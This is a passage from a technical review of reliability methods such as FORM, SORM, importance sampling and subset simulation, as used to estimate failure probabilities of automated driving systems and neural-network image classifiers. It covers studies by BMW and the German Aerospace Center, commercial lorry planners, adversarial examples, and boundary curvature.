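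On the approximation, this mixture agreed very well with plain Monte Carlo. It also needed fewer samples than adaptive importance sampling, which repeatedly adjusts a single density to the failures found so far. The engineers considered the adaptive method reliable only for up to about 20 inputs and one dominant failure region. On the real simulator, the two methods again agreed and the mixture needed fewer runs. It used about 5,000 in addition to the first 1,000.

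The real simulator gave a much larger failure probability than the approximation, so the team now always runs the final samples on the simulator itself. This corrects the probability, but the centres still came from the approximation, so a failure region absent from it would have no centre. Adaptive sampling, which follows one region, might miss it too. Plain Monte Carlo could have shown whether such a region exists, but it would have taken too many simulator runs.

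Small errors in the centres did little harm to the estimates, which were fairly accurate in all cases. Sampling needed fewer runs to reach 10% accuracy when the engineers deliberately moved the centres into the failure region, and more runs when they moved them into the safe region.

Vehicle testing has also adopted other sampling methods from structural reliability. One family uses a fitted approximation to choose the next scenario to simulate, and *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (2022) traces it to that field.

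### BMW's safety framework

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW argued the safety of its first Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Daniel Straub, one of the paper's four authors, also worked on the line sampling and sensitivity methods described earlier.

The framework follows much of the structural engineer's procedure. BMW's engineers list hazardous scenarios and fit probability distributions to the conditions in those scenarios and to the performance of the car's components. They then simulate the system with random inputs, estimate the risk by sampling, and use local and global sensitivity analysis to see which uncertainties matter. Neither the abstract nor the outline of the framework mentions a design-point search, FORM or SORM, and the listed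 steps can work without a design-point search.

The framework relies instead on the structure of the system. In one example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. A Bayesian estimate puts their miss probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, two or more miss the same pedestrian with probability 0.000011. BMW would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to support that figure by testing the whole car as a black box.

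In system reliability terms, each pair of sensors is a cut set, and the failure probability depends on how the failures overlap. Werling and colleagues assume in this first analysis that the sensors fail independently, because they are a camera, a lidar and a radar. If fog blinded two of them in one encounter in 10,000, the failure probability would be about ten times as high, and separate tests of each sensor would not show the increase. The numbers in the paper are illustrative and do not measure the actual car's safety.

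### Estimating the probability without a design point

In *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues estimated the probability of injury as well as of collision. They described each cut-in with 15 inputs and fitted a mixture of normal distributions to 12,443 recorded cases. Their g falls as the car needs more of its available braking to avoid a crash, and if the car does crash, g falls further as the collision speed rises. The samples can therefore progress from mild to severe collisions, and a single analysis gives the probabilities of several injury levels.

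| | Subset simulation (average of 36 analyses) | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.000021 | 0.0000066 |
| Critical injury or worse | 0.0000022 | 0.00000053 |
| Simulator runs | 96,000 per analysis | 193 million |

Subset simulation used 2,000 times fewer runs than Monte Carlo, but its estimates are three to four times too high. The standard deviation between analyses was only about 12%, so repeating the analysis would not have revealed the error. Gyllenhammar and colleagues suggest that subset simulation reaches the extreme end of the injury-risk curve, which the Monte Carlo sample does not. That cannot explain the gap for critical injuries, because if such extreme collisions supplied the missing probability, the 193 million Monte Carlo runs would have included at least 320 of them, and they included none. A more likely cause may be that the first stage kept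 5% of its samples, while the published formula assumes 10% at every stage. If the program used the formula as printed, this mismatch alone would double the estimates.

The controller was a modified MathWorks example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. With full sensing, it failed so rarely that a Monte Carlo check would have taken billions of runs, so the researchers made failures more common by limiting its sensing range to 30 m. These methods are generally hard to judge on software good enough to sell, because reference values are seldom available except for weak controllers.

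In *Verifying Safety of Safety-Critical Systems With Rare Events via Optimistic Optimization*, Henning-Günther, Grujic and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center divide the input space into cells instead. They first use an optimiser to repeatedly split the cells where the simulated situations look most dangerous. They then draw importance samples from all the cells, choosing small, dangerous ones far more often than sampling in proportion to size would.

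Their main test was of a cruise controller in a car following one that braked. The two inputs, the lead car's speeds before and after braking, were uniformly distributed. A run counted as a failure, though not a collision, if the following car came more than 12.75 m closer than intended. Each repetition used 150 runs for the optimiser and 850 for sampling. All 40 repetitions found failures, while most plain Monte Carlo samples of 1,000 runs contained none. One repetition gave a 95% interval for the failure probability of 0.00003 to 0.0001.

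The method protects against a missed region. No cell gets less than half the sampling weight of any other, so with at most 150 cells no importance weight can exceed 300. In the earlier example of a part that cracks from heat or cold, a sample in the missed region would have had a weight of at least 730,000. The protection weakens as inputs are added, because the same number of cells has to cover a larger space. With four inputs, one of 20 repetitions had a variance high enough to raise the average above plain Monte Carlo's, although the median was still much lower.

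Cross-entropy importance sampling, which fits its sampling density to the failures found so far, also works poorly in complex traffic. In *Simulation-based Methods for the Validation of Highly Automated Driving*, Jesenski (2026) makes it practical for such traffic by adjusting the distributions of only the inputs that matter for the failure.

### Looking for likely failures in commercial software

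*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving lorry from Torc Robotics. The simulations added random errors to the perceived position of a nearby vehicle at every time step. Under these errors, a simple driver model common in academic work crashed in 40% of simulations. The commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000 simulations, so its failure probability in this scenario is probably below 0.0015. Finding failures in the simple model is therefore weak evidence that a method will find them in a commercial planner.

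Researchers tried two search methods on the commercial planner. The first, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to look for the most probable sequence of errors that causes a crash. For normally distributed errors with constant variance, that sequence is the design point. The second method trains a diffusion model, a neural network that generates samples, on the most dangerous error sequences found so far.

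| | Simulations | Share that crashed | Average log-probability of the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Stress testing produced far more crashes, but they were much less probable and all followed a similar pattern. It had learned to cause crashes reliably, but none came close to the most probable crash. Nine of the diffusion model's simulations ended in a crash. The lorry could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of these crashes, and the researchers attribute the other five to the planner.

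Neither method estimates a failure probability. The 94.6% figure refers to crashes under errors chosen to cause them, and Warner and colleagues did not reweight the results. Because they did not estimate a probability, they could work with many inputs and with a planner that they could run but not differentiate. This also suited their purpose of showing engineers what goes wrong. They based the size of the errors on an assumed upper limit for sensor error, not a measured one.

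*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) cites the design point as a forerunner of its search method. The search looks for the perception errors that score highest on a standard quality measure while still making the car break a driving rule. The score takes the place of probability density. The search first hides another vehicle from the planner for the shortest time that still causes a collision, then makes random changes and keeps those that improve the score. It found failures of two planners in five simulated scenarios. These failures were isolated in the planners' input space, which suggests that sampling around one would find few others.

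### Modelling choices that decide the answer

In the worked example, the FORM and SORM estimates of the failure probability differed by about 10%. Changes to the model can have a much larger effect. The table shows the failure probability, computed by numerical integration, when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption | p_f |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.00076 |
| Standard deviation of the detection distance is 15 m, not 12 m | 0.0028 |
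| Detection distance and the logarithm of deceleration have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.0041 |
| Failure means stopping less than 5 m from the queue | 0.0021 |
| The simulator adds random scatter of 3 m to the stopping distance | 0.00091 |

The scenario distribution matters most in its tails, and a search for failures readily exposes flaws there. In the cut-in study, the fitted distribution allowed some cars to begin the manoeuvre almost in front of the automated car instead of in the next lane. Subset simulation produced severe collisions from these starting positions. The uniform speed distributions in the German Aerospace Center's test make the method easy to compare with Monte Carlo, but the resulting probability has little bearing on real motorways.

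Correlation raises p_f in the example because rain can shorten the detection distance and reduce grip at the same time. *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025) estimates such dependence from almost 18 million braking events in Mercedes-Benz customers' cars. A copula built from a mixture of normal distributions consistently fitted better than a single Gaussian copula, which Most and others had used for driving scenarios. Whether it also fitted better than an ordinary mixture of normal distributions depended on the scenario. The cars send a report only when an assistance system detects a critical situation, so a p_f computed from these data applies to critical situations, and the analyst also needs to know how often they occur.

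*An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic* (2017) had already extended importance sampling for vehicles from independent inputs to mixtures of this kind.

The margin determines both what counts as failure and how easily a search can find it. In the cut-in study, only about 6% of ordinary samples gave a meaningful value for the braking the car needed. The other 94% gave no information about which direction led toward failure, so the researchers had to double the size of the first sample. A margin that stops changing at impact has a similar defect, because its value is the same for a scrape and a fatal crash.

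Design-point methods also require that the same inputs always give the same g. Henning-Günther and colleagues assume this and leave sensor noise out of their simulation. If a simulator draws its own random numbers, the analyst can meet this requirement by treating those numbers as extra inputs. The 3 m of scatter in the table needs only one extra input. Position errors in two directions, drawn ten times a second over a 20-second drive, would add 400 inputs.

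## Applying the methods to neural-network classifiers

An image classifier treats every pixel value as an input, so it has far more inputs than a traffic scenario. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 inputs. Szegedy and others showed in 2014 that a tiny, well-chosen change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the search for one an attack. Under normally distributed noise, the nearest adversarial example is the design point, so an attack that looks for it is a design-point search.

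### The nearest adversarial example

The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be an image of class y that it classifies correctly. The natural limit-state function is the logit margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other:

g(x) = z_y(x) − max z_k(x), for k ≠ y.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses this margin with the opposite sign and calls 1 − p_f the network's probabilistic robustness.

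Suppose every pixel value receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, so that x = x₀ + σu. No Rosenblatt or Nataf transformation is necessary, because u-space is just the space of images, centred on x₀ and divided by σ. The failure point nearest the origin is the misclassified image with the smallest Euclidean distance d from x₀. Therefore

β = d/σ, and FORM gives p_f ≈ Φ(−d/σ).

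If pixel values range from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 and d = 0.3, then β = d/σ = 3, and the network should misclassify about one noisy copy in 740. The nearest adversarial example doesn't depend on σ, so a single search gives the first-order estimate for every noise level.

The classifier is also a series system with one failure condition for each wrong class. A targeted attack searches for the design point of one condition, while an untargeted attack searches for the nearest design point across all conditions.

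### DeepFool and HL-RF

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, is the attack most like HL-RF. Both replace g by its tangent at the current point, but they move to different places on the plane where the tangent is zero. For two classes, the steps in u-space are

DeepFool: u_{k+1} = u_k − [g(u_k) / |∇g|²] ∇g
HL-RF: u_{k+1} = [(∇g·u_k − g(u_k)) / |∇g|²] ∇g.

DeepFool projects the current point onto the plane, while HL-RF projects the origin, which is the original image. The two methods agree on the first step, when the current point is the origin. After that, DeepFool takes the shortest path to the boundary from the current point, so it may not end at the boundary point nearest the original image.

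For g = 3 − u₂ − 0.3u₁u₂, DeepFool and HL-RF both go from the origin to (0, 3), where g is zero, and DeepFool stops there. HL-RF continues because the gradient at that point, (−0.9, −1), is not parallel to u. It eventually settles at (1.13, 2.24), which is 2.51 from the origin instead of 3. The first-order probability estimate is 0.0060 at HL-RF's point, 4.5 times the 0.00135 at DeepFool's. The direction check described earlier detects DeepFool's error, because the cosine at (0, 3) is 0.74 instead of 1.

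The difference is often much smaller. For the rope whose diameter varies, DeepFool would give a distance of 2.717, compared with the correct 2.714. The size of the difference depends on how far the gradient turns between the original image and the boundary. An analyst can use DeepFool to reach the boundary quickly and then continue with HL-RF, or use an attack that keeps the distance in its objective. As Zhang and colleagues explain, Szegedy's attack minimises a weighted sum of the distance and a term that favours misclassification, much like the merit functions used with HL-RF.

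### Testing the first-order relation with noise

If the boundary is flat, FORM also works in reverse, and the error rate in noise determines the distance to the nearest error:

d = −σΦ⁻¹(p_f).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used this relation to explain why adversarial examples are so close to ordinary images. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23 from the image. A typical noise vector with 3,072 components has length 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54, about 24 times that distance. A network can therefore classify 99% of very noisy images correctly and still fail after a tiny change toward the boundary, even if the boundary is a plane.

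They tested the relation on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps while staying within a set distance of the original. Most distances were close to 2.33σ, as the relation predicts. The biggest departures came from a network trained on adversarial examples to make it resist them. Its nearest known errors were further away than predicted, so FORM would put its error rate below the true 1%.

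Distances that match fairly well can still give very different probabilities. In one ImageNet example, a network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The relation predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246 (3.08σ), and the attack found one at 0.189 (2.36σ). FORM applied to the attack's distance gives a poodle rate of Φ(−2.36) = 0.009, nine times the observed rate.

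An untargeted attack found an error closer to the panda than the poodle error, an image 0.024 away that the network called an indri, a kind of lemur. This distance corresponds to β = 0.3, so if the boundary were flat, the network would label 38% of noisy copies as indris. The poodle comparison therefore tests FORM for one wrong class and does not give the panda's total failure probability. A similar example from CIFAR-10 is hard to use because its printed numbers are inconsistent. An error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 implies a distance of 0.115, but the published prediction is 0.081.

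Ford and colleagues also give a result that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a network misclassifies 1% of noisy images at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how much probability lies close to a set. For a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps the noisy images furthest from errors, and all five networks they measured were close to this limit. The theorem applies to the noisy images, but the original image may be further from an error.

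### What curvature does to the estimate

With thousands of inputs, even a slight curvature can explain a ninefold error. Suppose β = 3 and the boundary bends away from the image with κ = 0.00033 in each of the 3,071 sideways directions. The squared sideways length of a noise vector is close to 3,071, so noisy images meet the boundary about ½ × 0.00033 × 3,071 = 0.51 further out than the tangent plane. The failure probability is then about Φ(−3.51) = 0.00022, and FORM's 0.00135 is six times too high. If the boundary bends around the image equally slightly, p_f is about Φ(−2.49) = 0.0064, and FORM is nearly five times too low. When there are many small curvatures,

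p_f ≈ Φ(−β − ½Σκ_i).

Breitung's formula corrects in the same direction but gives 0.00029 in the first case.

The sum of the curvatures matters, so positive and negative ones can cancel. For the panda, the gap between 2.36 and 3.08 would require the curvatures to sum to about 1.4. The typical noise length of 31.4 implies about 154,000 inputs, so an average curvature of about 0.00001 would be enough. Ford and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices in which the boundary looked straight, but a curvature that small would not be visible in a plot.

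Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already linked the boundary's curvature to the effect of noise. They took the largest ball that touches the boundary at each point without crossing it, and defined the curvature as one over the smallest of these balls' radii. If the curvature is small enough, noise in a random direction must be roughly √n times as long as the shortest adversarial change to alter the class, where n is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55. An attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest one.

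Fawzi and colleagues' theorem for a random direction requires the distance d times the curvature to be below 0.2/n, or 0.000065 for CIFAR-10. Under that condition, Breitung's correction would change the first-order estimate by at most about 10%. They found that their estimates matched state-of-the-art networks very accurately. But their curvature measure has no sign, so it can bound the size of FORM's error but not show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

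### Signed curvatures and nearby boundaries

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured signed boundary curvatures around 50 CIFAR-10 images. They compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture. Both used smooth activation functions because the curvature calculation needs second derivatives. In their convention, curvature is positive when the boundary curves around the image, which corresponds to negative κ here. They confirm this by noting that the curvature at the nearest boundary point can be positive only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the image, which is the earlier condition κ > −1/β.

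Every boundary point they measured had curvatures of both signs. For the ordinary network, the average curvature tended to be positive after conversion to the sign convention used here, meaning that the boundary bends away from the image. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, and the difference was greater in directions found by attacks than in random directions.

Paiton and colleagues did not estimate failure probabilities, so any consequences for FORM and SORM have to be inferred. The positive average curvature suggests that FORM overestimates the failure probability at an ordinary network's boundary, as it did for the panda and the poodle. SORM's correction to FORM depends on βκ, which equals d times the curvature in pixel units. Adversarial training flattens the boundary but also increases d, so it does not necessarily make FORM more accurate.

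The table shows by how much. Paiton and colleagues first searched for the nearest error, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for 50 directions. Each percentage is the share of correctly classified images that stay correctly classified after a change of the given length.

| Length of change | Ordinary, nearest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, nearest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
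|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 11% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

Interpolating between the rows gives a median distance of about 0.11 for the ordinary network and 0.84 for the adversarially trained one. Curvature in pixel units would have to fall more than sevenfold just to keep βκ the same.

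For the ordinary network, 89% of the images had an error within 0.25 even along the tenth direction. A single flat boundary could not produce this, because every direction perpendicular to the direction of the nearest error would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. Either the boundary curves around the image further out, or other pieces of boundary are nearby. In both cases, FORM or SORM at one design point can miss much of the failure probability, even if the curvature at that point is accurate.

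Paiton and colleagues also sampled random directions within these subspaces. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions, which they take as evidence that adversarial examples are not isolated points. They left out directions in which the boundary lay beyond the valid pixel range, which were up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network, so the remaining distances may understate how far away the boundary is.

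In comparing curvature formulas, they report that a 2016 formula by Poole and others, which projects the Hessian onto the tangent plane, gives wrong results for spheres. On a sphere of radius 1 with ten inputs, its average error is 0.1, exactly what nine correct curvatures and one extra zero would produce. An extra zero would not affect SORM, because the standard calculation deletes it, and keeping it would only multiply Breitung's product by 1.

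### Sampling around an adversarial example

Computing thousands of small curvatures accurately is hard, but sampling around the design point can account for them without computing them. In the example with κ = 0.00033, about 500 samples would be enough to estimate the probability of 0.00022 to within 10%.

*Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks to find where to sample. Tit and Furon compared their method with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling on CIFAR-10 and the MNIST handwritten digits. They report accurate estimates for a variety of networks, but acknowledge that the method depends on the attack's effectiveness and cannot handle inputs with as many dimensions as ImageNet images.

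This work developed from methods closer to subset simulation. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, generated successively rarer events to test whether a network's failure probability was below a critical level. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) then added gradients, which earlier studies had ignored even though automatic differentiation supplies them for neural networks. Tit's thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), stresses how hard it is to apply classical reliability methods to the high-dimensional data typical of deep learning.

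Engineers can try the approach with *Statistical Reliability ML* (ThalesGroup, 2024), an open-source package from the French technology company Thales. It offers plain Monte Carlo, FORM and importance sampling for networks written in PyTorch. For FORM and importance sampling, it finds the most probable failure point with a Newton search or with attacks from the Foolbox library. Its last recorded update was in July 2024, a month after it was created.

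Tit and Furon's paper seems to have had limited direct follow-up. The University of Luxembourg's repository, which added the paper in January 2026, lists no Scopus citations for it. But work on failure probabilities under random noise has continued. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, cites the group's two earlier papers.

Zhang and colleagues use importance sampling to train networks instead of testing them. They draw altered images from a density proportional to the Gaussian noise density multiplied by e^(cf), where f is the network's classification loss and c is a constant. This is a softened version of the ideal sampling density, which would be zero wherever the network is correct. Each image gets a training weight proportional to e^(−cf), so images with higher loss count less. If cf is 1 for one image and 3 for another, their weights, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.88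 and 0.12. The method consistently improved probabilistic robustness in their experiments.

### Realistic inputs and missed errors

Real images rarely vary by independent noise on every pixel, because blur, rain and changes of lighting affect many pixels together. If the variation is normally distributed but correlated, the design point minimises Hasofer and Lind's distance, which accounts for the correlation. An ordinary attack ignores the correlation and so minimises the wrong distance.

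Suppose only the lighting varies, raising or lowering all 3,072 values by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A change of one standard deviation then has length 2.8, far longer than most adversarial changes, but an adversarial change of length 0.1 that brightens some pixels and darkens others has probability zero. The relevant failure is the point where brightening or darkening the whole image first changes its class, which a pixel-by-pixel attack does not search for.

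Even sensor noise is not exactly normal, because pixel values have limits. If a program sets negative values to zero, half of the noise on the black background of a handwritten digit disappears. The failure probability also applies to only one image. An engineer who wants the error rate in service has to average this probability over the images the system will encounter, including those it misclassifies without noise.

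An attack provides only an upper bound on β, because a nearer error may exist. With σ = 0.1, an attack that stops at 0.30 when the nearest error is at 0.24 gives a first-order failure probability of 0.00135 instead of 0.0082. Some defences make this more likely by causing gradients to vanish, which stalls attacks without removing the errors. Ford and colleagues recommend also testing with random noise, which requires no gradient. If an attack implies β = 5 but several of 10,000 noisy copies fail, the attack has missed a nearer error or the boundary is far from flat. For some kinds of network, Bai, Huang and colleagues replace the attack with mixed-integer programming, which can establish that no nearer error exists.

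## Checking whether a learned system meets the assumptions

Design-point methods work best on a smooth, continuous limit-state surface with few inputs and one dominant design point. A neural network or a driving simulator may meet none of these conditions. Most of the resulting errors leave signs that an analyst can look for, but a missed design point may leave none.

### What many inputs do to FORM and SORM

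A standard normal vector with n components has a length close to √n. With 101 inputs, nearly all samples lie about 10 units from the origin, while a design point u* with β = 3 is only 3 units away. The failure probability therefore depends on the shape of the failure surface far from u*, in directions perpendicular to the line from the origin to u*.

Suppose β = 3 and the surface bends away from the origin with κ = 0.02 in each of 100 sideways directions. One unit to the side, the surface is only 0.01 further out. But the squared sideways length of a random sample is about 100, and there the surface is ½ × 0.02 × 100 = 1 unit further out, so failure typically begins at about 4 instead of 3.

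| Estimate | p_f | Error |
|---|---|---|
| FORM | 0.00135 | 36 times too high |
| Breitung | 0.000073 | 2.0 times too high |
| Hohenbichler–Rackwitz | 0.000056 | 1.5 times too high |
| Tvedt | 0.000026 | 30% too low |
| Φ(−β − ½Σκ) | 0.000032 | 15% too low |
| Numerical integration | 0.000037 | |

Each curvature lowers the FORM estimate by only 3%, so no single one would alert an analyst to a problem. An analyst who computed the curvatures one at a time and stopped at the first small one would compute only one.

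On this surface, a typical failure is 9.7 units from u*, where the probability density is about 10⁻²² of the density at u*. Such failures still account for most of the failure probability because the region at that distance has so much more volume. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, study this geometry. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* cites them for the conclusion that choosing a suitable sampling density is practically impossible in strongly nonlinear problems of this kind.

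Breitung's formula is exact in the limit of large β when the number of inputs stays fixed. Katsevich and Katsevich (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Rare Events in High Dimensions*, prove how fast the number of inputs can grow with β. Let d be the number of sideways directions, n − 1. If the surface keeps its shape as β increases, the second-order estimate is accurate when d² is much smaller than β². Even at β = 5, this condition allows only a few inputs. They also show that it cannot be relaxed in general, because the relative error is proportional to d²/β² when βκ = 1 in every direction.

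Flatter surfaces allow more inputs. For a quadratic surface that bends equally in every direction, the error bound is proportional to

[dβκ/(1 + βκ)]² / β²,

or to 1/β² if that is larger. In the example the first expression is 3.6, so the theorem gives no assurance, and Breitung's formula is indeed wrong by a factor of two. If βκ were 0.01 instead of 0.06, the expression would fall to 0.11. Breitung's formula would then be only 6% too high with the same 100 directions, although FORM would still be 75% too high.

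FORM and SORM can be inaccurate even when the curvatures at u* are small. Katsevich and Katsevich give an example where the surface lies at β + |y|⁴/(24β³) for a sideways position y. Its curvature at u* is zero, so FORM and SORM give the same estimate. At β = 5 with ten sideways directions, the first correction to that estimate is about −20%. With 30 directions it is −160%, which is too large for the expansion to be usable.

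### What many inputs do to sampling

Sampling around the design point can still work when the formulas fail. On the surface in the table, samples with unit variance around u* give a 10% error after about 1,100 runs, while plain Monte Carlo needs 2.7 million. Au and Beck (2002) found in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* that design-point sampling remains applicable with many inputs if the covariance matrix of the sampling density stays close to the identity matrix. The next table shows why, for a flat surface at β = 3 and a 10% error.

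| Sideways standard deviation | Samples, 1 sideways direction | Samples, 100 sideways directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 350 | 7,300 |
| 1.0 | 339 | 339 |
| 1.1 | 350 | 1,900 |
| 1.2 | 360 | 59,000 |

The small losses in each direction multiply, so with 100 directions and a spread 20% too wide, the method is hardly better than plain Monte Carlo, which needs 74,000 runs.

Au and Beck also concluded that sampling densities centred on randomly generated failures are generally not applicable when there are many inputs. With 100 sideways directions, a random failure lies about 10 units to the side of u*. If the failure surface is flat, moving a single normal density from u* to that point multiplies the average squared weight by about e¹⁰⁰.

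Katsevich and Katsevich propose a sampling density that follows the curvature. It uses the adjusted sideways variance described earlier, 1/(1 + βκ), and adds an exponentially distributed distance beyond the quadratic surface. They prove that this density is close to the true distribution of failures when d is much smaller than β. However, the samples never fall on the near side of the quadratic surface. If the real surface dips below the quadratic one, they miss the failures between the two surfaces and the estimate is too low.

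### When few directions matter

Having thousands of inputs is not a problem if the failure depends on only a few combinations of them. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* describes samples as lying in a thin shell, close to its equator. This means that a sample is far from the origin but its position along α rarely exceeds 3, and only that position matters when the failure surface is flat. According to the paper, FORM may work well in many engineering problems with many inputs, but FORM itself gives no measure of its accuracy.

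*The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities* (Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller, 2010) examines the number of inputs and the nonlinearity of the structure together. A large number of inputs is a reason to check the surface, but does not by itself rule out the method.

Tong and Stadler (2022), in *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions*, use the most probable failure point to construct a good first sampling density, which they then improve with the samples, and to help identify a low-dimensional subspace that matters for the failure. If the sampling density keeps unit variance in all directions outside this subspace, the losses in the table above do not build up.

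Line sampling with about 20 lines parallel to α is a quick test of whether the surface is nearly flat. If it is, the crossings are close to β. In the example with 100 curvatures, they would cluster around 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.14, far enough from FORM's value of 3 to show that the surface is not flat. At six to eight runs per line, the test takes up to 160 runs, and about 34 lines would estimate the probability to within 10%. The test is especially useful for an image classifier, since tiny curvatures across thousands of pixels could explain the ninefold error in the ImageNet example.

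### Kinks

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and is a linear function in each. It bends only at the borders between regions, where its second derivatives do not exist. Everywhere else they are zero, so a program that computes SORM's curvatures from them returns the FORM estimate.

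One ReLU is enough to show the problem:

g = 3 − u₂ + max(0, u₁ − 0.1).

The limit-state surface consists of two planes, which are lines in this two-input case. It is level at u₂ = 3 up to u₁ = 0.1, then rises at 45°. The design point (0, 3) is on the level part, so FORM and SORM both give 0.00135, while numerical integration gives 0.00087. For a ReLU network, agreement between FORM and SORM is no evidence that either is accurate, though analysts often find it reassuring.

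Finite differences reveal the kink because the computed curvature changes inconsistently with the step size. It is 0 with a step of 0.1, 2.5 with a step of 0.2 and 0.9 with a step of 1. The earlier method of fitting half-parabolas to points on the surface handles the kink better. With points one unit to either side of the design point, it gives curvatures of 0 and 1.8, which lead to an estimate of 0.00094, 8% too high.

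When a corner of the failure region points towards the origin, the design point can be the corner. One example is g = 3 − u₂ + |u₁|, which needs two ReLUs. Failure requires both u₂ − u₁ and u₂ + u₁ to be at least 3. These conditions are independent and each has β = 2.12, so the exact probability is Φ(−2.12)², or 0.00029. FORM uses the corner's distance from the origin, which is 3, and gives 0.00135, nearly five times the exact probability.

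HL-RF also fails at this corner, alternating between (−1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5) and never reaching (0, 3). The direction check rejects (0, 3), the correct point, because the gradient on either side is 45° from the direction of that point. If the analyst can identify the planes that meet there, the formula for a parallel system gives the right answer. Otherwise, sampling is the simplest remedy because it needs no derivatives.

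### Jumps and plateaus

Driving software switches between control modes, chooses whether to brake or change lanes, and gains or loses track of obstacles. Any of these discrete changes can make g jump. If a simulator outputs only whether a collision occurred, g is piecewise constant.

Suppose u measures rain intensity and a car has a stopping margin of g = 5 − u metres while it can track an obstacle. At u = 2.5 the tracker loses the obstacle and the margin drops by 3 m, from 2.5 to −0.5. Failure therefore begins at u = 2.5 and has probability 0.0062, although g is never zero there. HL-RF steps from 0 to 5 and then alternates between 2 and 5 indefinitely. An analyst who extrapolated from the dry-weather runs would report β = 5 and a failure probability of 0.0000003, which is about 20,000 times too low.

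Bisection between the safe point at 2 and the failed point at 5 uses only the sign of g and locates the jump to within 0.02 in eight runs. A search along a line can still miss a crossing. If a mode switch makes the system fail only between 3.2 and 3.6 on some line, a search with steps of 1 finds the system safe at 3 and 4 and records a contribution of zero from that line instead of the correct 0.00053.

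Gerasimov and Vořechovský point out that rewriting g without changing the failure set can alter the results of methods that use g's numerical value. They also mention models that return no answer for some inputs. Their method connects the tested points into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in more dimensions, and classifies each one by its corners. A triangle counts as failure if all its corners fail, and needs more runs if it has both safe and failing corners. The method can miss a small, isolated failure region that lies inside a triangle with three safe corners.

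### Continuous margins, smoothing and noise

A better margin sometimes removes the plateaus. A driving simulator can return the closest distance to another vehicle, or the negative of the impact speed if they collide, instead of only whether the car crashed. For a classifier, the logit margin can be used. Changing the margin leaves the failure probability the same as long as the new margin reaches zero exactly when failure begins. A margin that reaches zero too early, such as one that counts every gap below 2 m as a failure, overestimates the probability of collision.

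Where a jump is unavoidable, averaging the outcome over small random shifts of the inputs replaces the jump with a slope that a gradient search can follow. However, computing the probability from the smoothed outcome biases the result, because the shifts add scatter to the inputs. For a flat surface at β = 3, shifts with a standard deviation of 0.3 in u-space raise the probability from 0.00135 to 0.0020, while shifts with a standard deviation of 0.1 raise it to 0.00142. The analyst can avoid this bias by using the smoothed system only to find sampling centres and running the original system on every sample.

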